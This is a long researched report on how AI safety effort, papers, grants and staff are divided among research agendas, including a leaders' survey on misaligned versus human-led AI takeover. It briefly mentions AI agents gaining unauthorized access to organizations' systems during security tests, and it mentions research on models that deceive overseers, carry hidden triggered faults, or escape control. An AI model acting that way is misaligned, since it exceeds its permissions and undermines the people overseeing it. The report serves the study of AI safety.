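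The organizer who replied thought this description fair for an event about existential risk. A second commenter said the reply missed the point, because other groups also care about existential risk. They listed people around MIRI, the campaign group Pause AI, academic machine learning, Anthropic, and a looser group concerned with interactions among many AI systems and institutions. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of these five groups were "decently" represented.

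The second commenter was more concerned about whether the Summit had included the strongest critics of the majority view, such as Yudkowsky, and guessed that it had done a middling job of this. They also doubted that everyone at such a large gathering could count as a leader.

The result for misaligned takeover depends much more on who was invited than the result for AI-enabled human takeover does. Four more respondents choosing "much more" would have raised the average for misaligned takeover to zero, while it would have taken 23 more choosing "much less" to lower the average for human takeover to zero. A few more guests from MIRI might therefore have erased the lean against work on misaligned AI, but they could hardly have reversed the preference for work on human takeover.

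Jan also described a possible echo chamber. Prominent people had written memos calling for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, the organizers had put some of these on the reading list, and attendees then took the survey. The results might partly reflect how persuasive the memos were.

The organizer conceded that some attendees answered after reading the memos and the agenda, which included talks on the same risk, but thought the effect was smaller than Jan suggested. The organizers highlighted certain memos only at the beginning and soon ranked memos by attendees' votes. Memos about risks from aligned AI did well in those votes, while some of the highlighted memos did less well. The organizer also thought that many attendees had probably taken the survey before reading much, and that many had thought about these questions long before the Summit.

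The votes are weak evidence against an echo chamber, since people could have upvoted the memos after being persuaded by them. Comparing early and late survey responses would be better evidence, because it would show whether support for work on human takeover rose after the memos circulated. This comparison is possible only if the survey recorded when each person answered, and the organizer did not have the full data.

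Some independent evidence suggests that concern about concentrated power extends beyond the Summit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 specialists in late 2025, and their estimates placed power centralization among the five most severe AI harms of the next five years. But they were judging severity rather than the need for more effort, and many may have been thinking of something much less extreme than a permanent dictatorship.

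The commenter Jan also suspected that respondents had read "on the current margin" in two ways, some assuming a growing budget and others a fixed one, so the slightly negative score for misaligned AI did not surprise him.

The ambiguity makes a score close to zero hard to interpret. Under a fixed budget, −0.14 means a small shift of resources away from misaligned AI, but under a growing budget it means the average respondent wanted little or none of the new money spent on that risk. The order of the two takeover scenarios is more reliable, because human takeover scored 0.92 points higher and each respondent presumably used the same assumption for both.

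### Since February 2026

The survey took place before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during security tests. These incidents may have changed the leaders' priorities, but the direction is hard to guess. They could make misaligned takeover seem more likely, but could also lead companies and governments to spend more on preventing it, leaving less for others to do.

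No later survey appears to have asked AI safety leaders where additional effort should go. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with very good forecasting records) and the general public, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Its main findings are about how likely various harms are, not which of them deserve more resources.

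The institute asked about catastrophes in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly by 2030, and a 2% chance if progress is slow. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert also gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. These forecasts are not directly comparable with the Summit's scores, because a democracy can become authoritarian without anyone gaining permanent power, and an AI system could take control without killing a tenth of humanity.

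The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the future of national security* surveyed 111 national security professionals about topics including loss of control over AI. They came from government, the armed forces, academia and technical fields, so their answers don't show whether safety leaders have changed their minds.

*Solving the Right Problem*, a project by the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute, aims to bring researchers closer to agreement on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. It begins with a review of published threat models and the categories researchers use to classify them. A later survey could use such a review to separate sudden from gradual takeover, with questions about how likely each is and how high a priority it should be for additional effort.

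## How are alignment papers divided among research agendas?

Interpretability is the most common subject of AI safety papers at the leading machine learning conferences, accounting for 28% of those accepted since 2019. Scheming and deception account for 1.5%. Paper counts show where some of the effort went, while safety leaders were asked in February 2026 where they wanted more of it. The counts don't show why researchers chose their subjects, and they miss a great deal of work that never becomes a paper.

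### Conference papers since 2019

The most detailed breakdown comes from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 study of all 55,794 papers accepted at the conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 up to, but not including, NeurIPS 2026. The researchers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort each paper, by title and abstract, into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains.

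This produced 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2% of the total. The conferences accepted nine safety papers in 2019 (0.3% of their papers), 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. In 2026, ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999, or 8.3% of their papers. Three quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026, so the breakdown mostly describes recent work. The table describes each term by its usual meaning.

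| Subdomain | Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What happens inside a trained model | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | Training that makes a model behave as intended | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | Reliability when someone manipulates a model's inputs | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | Deliberate attacks on a model to find its faults | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | Filters and other barriers against harmful use | 199 | 8.5% |
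| Scalable oversight | Supervision of work that people can't easily check | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous capability evals | Tests for abilities that could cause serious harm | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | Detection of bad behavior while a system is running | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from interactions between AI systems | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | Systems that mislead their overseers | 34 | 1.5% |
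| Agent foundations | The mathematics and philosophy of goal-directed systems | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | Laws, standards and institutions | 26 | 1.1% |
| Control | Safe use of a system that may be misaligned | 9 | 0.4% |
| Strategy and forecasting | How AI may develop and how to prepare for it | 8 | 0.3% |
| Model organisms | Models built to show a fault so that people can study it | 5 | 0.2% |
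| Biorisk | AI and biological weapons or accidents | 3 | 0.1% |
| AI welfare | Whether AI systems have interests that matter morally | 2 | 0.1% |

None of the 17 research agendas has goal misgeneralization in its name. A paper on the subject, such as the CoinRun study, might be counted under alignment training or adversarial robustness, and readers couldn't identify it from the totals.

Each paper also counts in only one subdomain. A paper that uses interpretability tools to catch a deceptive model, for example, might count under interpretability but not scheming. The language model classified 34 papers as mainly about scheming and deception, and an unknown number of others are also relevant to that subject.

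As in the surveys, the ranking depends on how finely the researchers divided each topic. Adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards all deal largely with people who try to make a model misbehave. Combined, they would have 783 papers, or 34%, and rank ahead of interpretability.

Classification errors matter most for the small subdomains. Moving 17 papers from interpretability to scheming, for example, would raise the scheming total by half and lower the interpretability total by less than 3%. The researchers found the boundary between safety and neighboring topics such as explainability fuzzy, so they published the language model's reasoning for every paper.

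The researchers wanted to score each paper for its relevance to existential risk, but they found that language models did this poorly and that even human judgments could contradict one another. The total therefore includes papers on narrow problems that have little to do with catastrophe. For example, a paper on stopping a chatbot from insulting its users could count as much as one on stopping it from helping to build a weapon.

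Most of the papers also seem to come from outside the community that the surveys polled. The researchers searched the full texts for links to a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders, and about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had at least one. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of the 954 retrievable papers from 2026, or 16%. These figures are too low, because the search covered only listed organizations and missed about a tenth of affiliations. Even so, the conference totals are weak evidence of what people at places such as MIRI or Redwood Research choose to work on. They reflect the interests of a much larger group of machine learning researchers, many of whom may never have considered which existential risk scenario is most likely.

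### Arb Research's review of 2025

Much safety research appears as blog posts or preprints, so a count of conference papers misses it. Arb Research, a consultancy, includes both in its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which sorts work from the year to 30 November 2025 into about 70 research agendas.

Arb treats an agenda as a loose grouping that can span several papers and organizations. The grouping may be based on a shared method, a shared aim, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Some agendas are tightly organized, such as Anthropic's work on the circuits inside neural networks, while others have no leader and their researchers hardly see themselves as a group.

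Arb collected preprints with terms such as "AI safety" in the title or abstract, the papers of about 120 safety researchers, and posts from the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two websites where alignment researchers publish. It used language models for some of the initial sorting, and people then checked and reclassified the links. According to its *Methodology* page, the review includes about 700 of the more than 2,000 links collected. The reviewers are not specialists in most of the agendas and spent only about two hours on each entry, but they asked 50 technical researchers to look over the parts closest to their own work.

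The review leaves out misuse, policy, strategy, AI rights and indirect risks. This excludes most work on AI-enabled human takeover, so the review cannot show whether researchers work more on misaligned AI takeover than on human takeover.

The agendas contain about 770 outputs in total, though some may be counted more than once. About 29% belong to what Arb calls black-box safety, in which researchers try to understand and control a model's behavior without relying on its internal workings. Interpretability accounts for 26%, close to its share of the conference papers. Evaluations account for 24%, theory for 8% and work on groups of AI systems for 8%. The rest is about using AI systems to supervise other AI systems, or building systems that are safe by design.

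Both sources show a high share for interpretability, which is some evidence that the high share isn't limited to conferences. But control has 22 outputs in Arb's single year and only nine papers in about eight years of conferences, so someone relying on the conference count alone would badly underestimate the amount of work on it.

The number of outputs also does not show how many people work on an agenda. Arb estimates that "iterative alignment", in which teams at AI companies adjust a trained model until its output improves, occupies more than 500 full-time staff "in some sense". The two agendas with that name have 18 outputs between them, while sparse coding, an interpretability technique that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler parts, has 44. A company's alignment staff may spend most of the year improving a product, while academic interpretability groups have strong reasons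 to write papers.

Iterative alignment also rests on assumptions that conflict with the sharp left turn. Arb says the approach makes sense if "things are generally smooth" and if the relevant capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment, whereas Soares expects nearly the reverse. The 500 people were not asked whether they hold the assumptions Arb describes, and some may consider the work useful in case progress turns out to be smooth.

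### Agendas that deal with misgeneralization or a jump

Arb guessed which well-known alignment problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded, using a list of problems by the researcher David Dalrymple. It matched at least 15 agendas to goal misgeneralization, listed as "Goals misgeneralize out of distribution". These agendas include sparse coding, data filtering, red-teaming and several on groups of AI systems, and together they have 213 outputs, about 28% of the total.

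Counting only agendas that mention goal misgeneralization gives a far smaller number. RL safety, which aims to make reinforcement learning agents more reliable, explicitly lists goal misgeneralization among its core problems and has 11 outputs, or 1.4%. Another agenda, which aims to align AI systems with human practices and institutions instead of with separate goals, mentions goal misgeneralization as one of several problems it might solve. Including that agenda raises the share to 2.5%.

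The 2.5% and 28% figures differ because they rest on different definitions of working on a problem. Arb's tag for sparse coding is reasonable, since the technique might help reveal that a model has the wrong goal. But most of the 44 sparse coding outputs could be about improving the technique rather than addressing a particular failure.

No agenda in the review has a sudden, broad jump in capability as its stated target. Six come fairly close:

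| Agenda | Outputs | Connection with a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability | 14 | Detecting abrupt changes inside a model during training, in order to predict when dangerous abilities will emerge |
| Agent foundations | 10 | Theory for designs that stay safe when a very capable system reflects on itself |
| Supervising AIs improving AIs | 8 | Ways to track changes in behavior as AI systems help improve other AI systems |
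| High-actuation spaces | 7 | Methods that would still work if future AI systems ran on a different kind of computation |
| Tiling agents | 4 | Ways for a system to modify itself without losing its goals |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | 4 | Using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, and measuring where this breaks down |

These 47 outputs make up about 6% of the total. All six agendas could also be useful if capabilities rose gradually. Developmental interpretability, for instance, studies sudden changes in what a model has learned, but a model can suddenly master one kind of task without becoming much more capable overall. Weak-to-strong generalization experiments compare two existing models, so they can measure the effect of a gap in ability but not of one system crossing that gap by itself.

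The absence of an agenda aimed at the jump is weaker evidence than it may seem. Arb warns that it mostly finds "legible work on legible problems", the sort people already know how to write papers about. It also says that omission from its list is not strong evidence that a paper or researcher is irrelevant.

### Preprints and double counting

Counts of preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for a conference to accept them, show the same rapid growth. A 2026 history of the field, built from 323 documented events, includes searches of the preprint server arXiv for each year:

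| Year | All safety papers, each counted once | Interpretability search | Human-feedback search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | 69 | 25 |
| 2022 | 427 | 81 | 43 |
| 2023 | 890 | 125 | 275 |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 257 | 1,010 |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 657 | 1,777 |

It is a coincidence that there are 657 interpretability preprints from 2025 and also 657 conference papers from all years. The human-feedback search covered work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and related ways to train models on people's preferences.

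The history's compiler ran a separate search for each of 23 research directions, and a single paper could match several of them. Dividing one search's count by the total therefore does not give that agenda's share of papers. For example, a paper that uses sparse coding to study how human feedback makes a model more honest could match the searches for interpretability, human feedback and honesty, and add three to the total. Some directions are also part of others. The human-feedback search includes constitutional AI, in which a model learns from written principles, and the search for "alignment" covers nearly everything.

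The compiler therefore ran one combined search that counts each paper once. This gives a more reliable total but doesn't divide the papers among directions. The total may not include all the human-feedback papers. Their number rose 71-fold in four years, compared with roughly elevenfold for all safety papers, partly because companies adopted the technique as a standard way to train commercial models. A paper on making a chatbot's answers more popular matches the human-feedback search whether or not its author cares about safety.

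The wording of a search can also greatly change its results. The word "interpretability" matched papers from all over machine learning, and removing it reduced the count severalfold. The search for truthfulness returned so much ordinary work on factual errors that the compiler left its results out of the field's total.

Estimates of the field's size vary by project. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 known papers, gathered some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and used the language model Claude to select those clearly about safety. Its database now holds close to 4,000 papers. The combined preprint search found about 7,700 for 2021 to 2025, nearly twice as many in a shorter period, while the conference study found 2,319 from 2020 onward.

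Each of these numbers may be right under its own definition of AI safety research. *How we define AI safety tools*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, explains that no objective definition exists and that any count is an estimate. The percentages for individual agendas also depend on the definition, because a looser one includes more papers on some subjects than on others.

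### Alignment writing in 2022

An earlier study let the categories emerge from the texts. For Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, the starting point was a collection of articles from the Alignment Forum, arXiv and other sources. A language model turned each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that articles with similar wording had similar numbers. The researchers then used a standard clustering method to divide the articles into five groups. They named the groups after skimming some of the articles and looking at who had written the most in each:

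- agent alignment, about systems that act in an environment
- alignment foundations, about the basic concepts of the field
- tool alignment, about systems that turn an input into an output, such as the language models of the time
- AI governance
- value alignment, about learning what people want

The algorithm formed the groups, but people named them and decided which papers to include in the collection. At first, the number of preprints seemed to fall after 2020 because the researchers had relied on existing reading lists, many of which nobody had updated since then. When they trained a program to recognize alignment papers and searched more widely, they found a rapid increase instead.

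The alignment foundations group contained most of the field's influential early work but had few connections with research on agents and tools. Most of the group's work appeared on the Alignment Forum, and a few people wrote much of it. Much of the theoretical work on how a very capable system might behave would fall in this group, so a count restricted to conferences would have missed most of that work.

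By 2026, the place of publication explains less of agent foundations' small share. The agenda makes up 1.2% of the conference papers and 1.3% of the outputs in Arb's review, even though Arb searched the Alignment Forum. The labels may not mean the same thing, and Arb lists several related kinds of theory under other names. The broader category of theory has a share of 8%. Agent foundations has also lost some researchers, since MIRI, which did much to create it, moved from technical research to communications and policy in 2024.

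### What AI companies publish

AI companies publish a different mix, with more work on human feedback and very little on some newer topics. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted 80 safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024 and assigned each to the approach that fitted it best.

| Approach | Papers | Share |
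|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning, or removing a model's dangerous abilities | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% |

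Again, no category is named after goal misgeneralization. The closest is robustness, which the report defines partly as reducing unintended behavior in new situations, but that category also includes work on capability failures.

Delaney and colleagues also asked which safety research companies have an incentive to do. A safety technique may protect a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. Human feedback does all three to some extent, which may explain its large share of papers better than any theory of how a catastrophe would happen. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to have little extra incentive to work on model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design, and conclude that progress on these may be slow without outside funding.

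The report's first version counted 61 papers because faulty code had left out some relevant ones. The corrected version has 80, which is still few enough that the percentages are sensitive to what the search missed. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a summary from IAPS, the think tank that published the report, still gives the total as 61.

Some gaps remained after the correction. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a LessWrong post sharing the report, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind estimated that the count omitted about half of his company's work on mechanistic interpretability. He listed three papers, two blog posts and, under a broader definition, two more papers. Adding the first three papers would raise interpretability's share from 24% to 27%, and adding all seven items would raise it to 30%, if the search missed nothing in the other categories.

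Delaney replied that the missing papers had neither the right keywords in their titles nor a link from the company's website. He accepted this as a limitation but didn't add them, because doing so for one company would have made the comparison inconsistent. The count also included some short research updates that Anthropic's website described as papers, but not similar posts by the DeepMind team, so a difference between two companies can come from what they call a paper.

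No later study appears to have repeated this breakdown. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) reused part of the data in a much larger collection of 9,439 papers on generative AI, from five companies and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. It focuses mainly on the safety and reliability of AI systems after release. Strauss, Moore and colleagues note in the following month's version, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), that the earlier count covers only safety research before deployment. The larger study therefore extends the period but does not update the 11 categories.

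The 2024 figures are probably a poor guide to the companies' present work, because agendas can grow quickly. Emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave much more broadly, was new in 2025 and already has 17 outputs in Arb's review.

### Work that leaves no paper

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accept only 20% to 30% of submissions, so counts of their papers can misrepresent how research is divided if reviewers favor some agendas over others. For example, if researchers submitted 100 papers on each of two agendas, and reviewers accepted 30 on the familiar one and 15 on the unfamiliar one, the count would suggest twice as much work on the familiar agenda. Acceptance rates for individual safety agendas are not available, so the size of this effect is unknown.

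Companies also keep some of their research private. Delaney and colleagues suggest they might do so because a result could help competitors build more capable systems, because describing a defense could help attackers get past it, or because staff don't want to spend time writing a paper. Secrecy probably affects some agendas more than others. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability fairly safe to publish but think companies may have good reasons to withhold some robustness work. Published papers would then overstate interpretability's share of companies' research.

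Counting papers also gives a minor result the same weight as a major one. The creator of the 4,000-paper database thinks most of the papers in it have little substance and exist because academics need publications. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research commented on Stein-Perlman's post that counting papers wasn't a good way to compare companies with outside researchers. Stein-Perlman agreed that the method was crude, because it ignores quality and sometimes misses valuable work that isn't a paper.

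Kirchner and colleagues warned that counting articles favors questions that are easier to write about, and that people may avoid documenting some important topics because the information could be dangerous. Abrupt misgeneralization is also hard to study by experiment. A researcher can move the coin in CoinRun and publish the result, but cannot yet put a system through the kind of jump Soares describes and check whether it stays aligned. Someone who takes the scenario seriously might develop theory and post it on a forum, improve an interpretability method that could help after such a jump, or leave technical research for policy work, as MIRI did. The forum post and the policy work would usually not appear in the conference data, and the improved method would probably be counted as interpretability.

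## Where does the money for AI safety research go?

A 2026 history of AI safety lists $763.6 million in grants. Field-building, which covers the funds, fellowships and institutions that help other people do research, received 43% of the money. Interpretability received only 0.1%, although it is the subject with the most conference papers. The history's compiler, who also ran the preprint searches for 2021 to 2025, found 79 grants with a known funder, amount and year, none of them from 2026.

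Philanthropists provided slightly more than half of the money:

| Source | Amount | Largest funders |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | $415.4 million | Open Philanthropy, $176.8 million; Survival and Flourishing Fund, $144.0 million |
| Governments | $339.0 million | UK AI Security Institute, $159.0 million; the British research agency ARIA, $74.0 million |
| Companies | $9.2 million | AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group |

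Until 2020 nearly all the money for AI safety research came from philanthropy. Government money became important in 2023, when countries began to set up safety institutes.

The compiler also gave each grant a research direction:

| Direction | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Field-building | $326.1 million | 42.7% |
| Evaluations | $96.7 million | 12.7% |
| Interpretability | $1.04 million | 0.1% |
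| All other directions combined | $256.2 million | 33.5% |
| No specific direction | $83.6 million | 10.9% |

The compiler gives no dollar total for agent foundations, the theoretical agenda closest to Soares's concerns, but includes it among the directions that received more money than their preprint counts would predict. This may be because the preprints are undercounted, since a keyword search misses work posted only on forums and papers written before the term "agent foundations" existed.

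Some of the categories are broad. Field-building includes the UK government's £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. That is $125 million at the compiler's exchange rate, or 38% of the category's total. Government bodies in Canada, Australia, the US and the EU account for nearly four fifths of the evaluations money. The Canadian and Australian entries are announced budgets covering four or five years, and Canada's institute also backs a British fund for alignment research, so it doesn't work only on evaluations.

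An announced budget may also never be spent. The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, announced about $160 million when it launched in 2022. It had paid $18.7 million to named AI safety recipients (perhaps $32 million in all) by the time the exchange collapsed that November.

A grant's label can also describe research that the recipient began only later. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research $20.1 million in 2021 and 2022, and the FTX Future Fund gave it $6.6 million. The compiler counts these grants as support for AI control but dates Redwood's formal control agenda to 2023, so some of the $26.7 million probably paid for other research.

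### Two totals for one funder

The history lists individual grants from Open Philanthropy that add up to $176.8 million, but its yearly totals for the funder add up to about $304.5 million. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

Adding these figures together would count many dollars twice. In March 2017, for example, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. That grant makes up most of the $43.2 million Open Philanthropy spent in 2017, so adding it to that total would give $73.2 million.

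Subtracting one figure from the other doesn't reveal the missing grants either, because the yearly totals mostly cover technical safety and stop in 2024. The individual grants also include governance funding, such as $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Open Philanthropy's grants database shows about $28 million for technical safety in 2024, but the organization itself has put the total at about $50 million.

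### The small interpretability total

Interpretability research must cost far more than the $1.04 million in recorded grants. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists ten organizations and research groups that work mainly on interpretability, with the equivalent of about 122 full-time staff. The recorded grants for all years combined come to about $8,500 per full-time equivalent.

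Forty of the 122 work at Anthropic, which pays its own staff. Salaries are not grants, so the list would look the same however much Anthropic spent. If each of the 40 cost $250,000 a year, the bill would be $10 million a year, about ten times the grants recorded for the whole subject. (McAleese puts each organization in one category, so some of these people may do other safety work.)

Investors pay for some of the rest. Goodfire, an interpretability company that McAleese lists with about 29 staff, raised $50 million in a single funding round. The history reasonably keeps such investments separate from grants because investors expect a return.

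The choice matters for one of the history's main findings, that interpretability has about 37 times as many preprints as its grants would predict. For a direction with *P* preprints and *M* dollars of grants, the compiler calculated

*P* ÷ (*r* × *M*),

where *r* is the average number of preprints per dollar across the field. A result of 1 means that a direction has as many preprints as its money would predict. Adding Goodfire's $50 million to the $1.04 million, while keeping *r* the same, lowers the result from 37 to about 0.75. Interpretability would then seem to have slightly more money than its preprints would predict.

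Some interpretability researchers also receive grants that aren't labeled as interpretability funding. In April 2022, Open Philanthropy announced $14.5 million for researchers working in several directions (*Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, 2022). One recipient was David Bau of Northeastern University, whose group McAleese counts under interpretability.

General support for an organization is even harder to divide. The research organization FAR.AI received more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), and planned to use them to expand its research and field-building. Its staff can move from one agenda to another without a change in the grant record.

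### How much the list leaves out

The 79 grants are only a small part of AI safety funding. *Announcing Trace* introduces a database that tracks $2.8 billion of it from more than 700 funders since 2003. The history's list covers about 27% of that amount. Trace's total is approximate because it includes rough estimates where funders don't publish figures, but the gap is too large to be due to those estimates.

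The same team compiled *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which gives best guesses for the main funders:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
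| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

The estimate of Coefficient Giving's funding for 2025 alone is more than twice the total of its individual grants listed in the history for all years. The estimate includes policy and other work as well as technical research.

Together, these six funders gave about $535 million in 2025 and may give $1.75 billion in 2026, although some of the money may be counted in two rows. The forecasts are rough. For Longview, the compilers doubled the amount its website showed it had moved in the first half of the year.

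McAleese cites far lower estimates for earlier years in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*: about $9 million for the whole field in 2017 and about $40 million from the effective altruism movement in 2019. Spending has clearly grown many times over, but these estimates cover different donors and kinds of work, so they don't give an exact growth rate.

The larger sources sort money by funder or broad cause, so only the short list breaks it down by research agenda. Small omissions from the list could change that breakdown a great deal. If 1% of the $2 billion missing from the list had gone to interpretability, the total for that agenda would rise from $1 million to about $21 million.

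### What Open Philanthropy asked for

Funders' calls for proposals show which problems they wanted researchers to work on. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical safety research in 21 areas. Open Philanthropy marked eight of these areas as favorites and set a high bar for proposals in three.

Several of the 21 areas deal with generalization failures, in which a system behaves well in training but badly in new situations. One is theoretical work on why models "generalize well or poorly in different cases". Another, a favorite, is estimating the probability of bad behavior that is rare in testing but common after release.

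Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP Research Areas* (2025), the detailed guide to the call, makes a distinction much like the one in the CoinRun study. For research on inputs that make a model misbehave, the funder wanted cases in which the model competently pursues a bad goal, not ones in which it makes a mistake or misunderstands. It expected failures caused by incompetence to become rarer as models improved. For work on models with deliberately hidden faults, it was especially interested in faults triggered by a change in the model's situation rather than by a particular phrase.

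Open Philanthropy's explanation for choosing the 21 areas is close to Soares's argument, although none of the areas is about a sudden jump in capability. Open Philanthropy wrote that human-level AI systems could do AI research themselves and push capabilities far beyond the human level. Many safety techniques would then probably fail, because they rely on the system being unable to outwit people completely. The funder was "far from confident" that any existing technique would keep working and thought that the remaining problems needed fundamental research.

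This resembles the second of Krakovna's three claims, that alignment techniques stop working during the transition. But Open Philanthropy's reasoning also applies to a gradual transition. A technique that fails once systems become intelligent enough to deceive their overseers would fail whether they reached that level in a week or over ten years.

The area "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence" best fits Soares's request for new approaches, since it meant entirely new agendas for systems far more capable than people. It was one of three areas with a high bar for funding, along with conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and the design of more transparent models.

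The funder may have considered the problem important despite setting a high bar. It called the possibility that no current approach would work for superintelligence "important and salient", and said that its list favored areas its grant evaluators knew well and was not a ranking of the most important research. Still, a theoretical proposal for surviving a sharp left turn would have been harder to get funded than an experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

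The call describes the work Open Philanthropy hoped to fund, which may differ from what it eventually funded. It could spend more than $40 million if it received enough good proposals, and it was open to some outside the 21 areas.

### The UK's Alignment Project and other funders

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) names generalization failures in its call for alignment research. Its Alignment Project began in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. UK AISI announced another £12 million along with the first 60 grants, bringing the total to £27 million.

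UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* says the project funds research that aims either to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, or to design systems that don't attempt them.

One of its research areas is learning theory, the study of how training shapes what a system learns. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* explains that a model can do well on its training objective "yet act unsafely in a different setting". This may happen because its inputs change, as they did when the coin moved in CoinRun. The description also covers misspecified rewards, hostile prompts and failures of human oversight, so a grant for learning theory may not be for work on goal misgeneralization.

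The institute also warns that methods that work for today's models "may not hold up tomorrow" as systems become more capable and autonomous. Like Open Philanthropy's warning, this is compatible with both gradual failure and a sharp left turn.

*The Alignment Project Research Agenda* explains that the project deliberately chose areas that its organizers thought the AI safety community underrated. Its list therefore partly reflects where they thought more money would help, rather than which failure they thought most likely. The organizers also had practical reasons for how much detail they gave each area. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* acknowledges that many of their alignment questions were about scalable oversight and debate, in which AI systems argue for different answers so that a person can judge them. The organizers planned to develop the other areas to a similar level later.

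The other large funders have their own priorities. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants ways to restrict AI, including liability laws, speed limits and off-switches, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Off-switches could help against a sharp left turn if people used them in time, but they could also help against most other dangers from AI. Macroscopic Ventures concentrates on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between advanced AI systems. The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience program covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people.

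### How many people work on each subject

Salaries make up much of the cost of research, so staff numbers are another indication of where the money goes. McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

Excluding organizations that had closed, his technical list contains these numbers of people:

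| Category | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed or general technical safety | 210 | 34% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 16% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 13% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| AI control | 11 | 2% |
| Multi-agent alignment | 11 | 2% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1% |
| Other categories | 30 | 5% |

Arb Research names goal misgeneralization as a core problem in reinforcement learning safety, so that category, with 29 people, is the closest match. No category is specifically about sudden gains in capability.

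McAleese found organizations with an AI search tool and estimated their staff numbers from their websites. His list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40, and he classes all 30 people he counts at Google DeepMind under mixed research.

A commenter named Ben objected that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organizations, which leaves out many academics who do the same work elsewhere, and McAleese agreed. The figure for non-technical work may be too high. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the most relevant topics, and McAleese accepted that he might have overestimated.

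### MIRI's move away from technical research

Technical alignment research is no longer MIRI's main activity. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI wants governments to agree to halt progress toward AI systems smarter than humans until people understand much better how to make them safe.

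The organization had changed direction several times before. Its founders set out in 2000 to build such systems as quickly as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided this assumption was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. It focused on agent foundations from 2013 and a more engineering-based program from 2017. In December 2020, Soares wrote that this program had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort.

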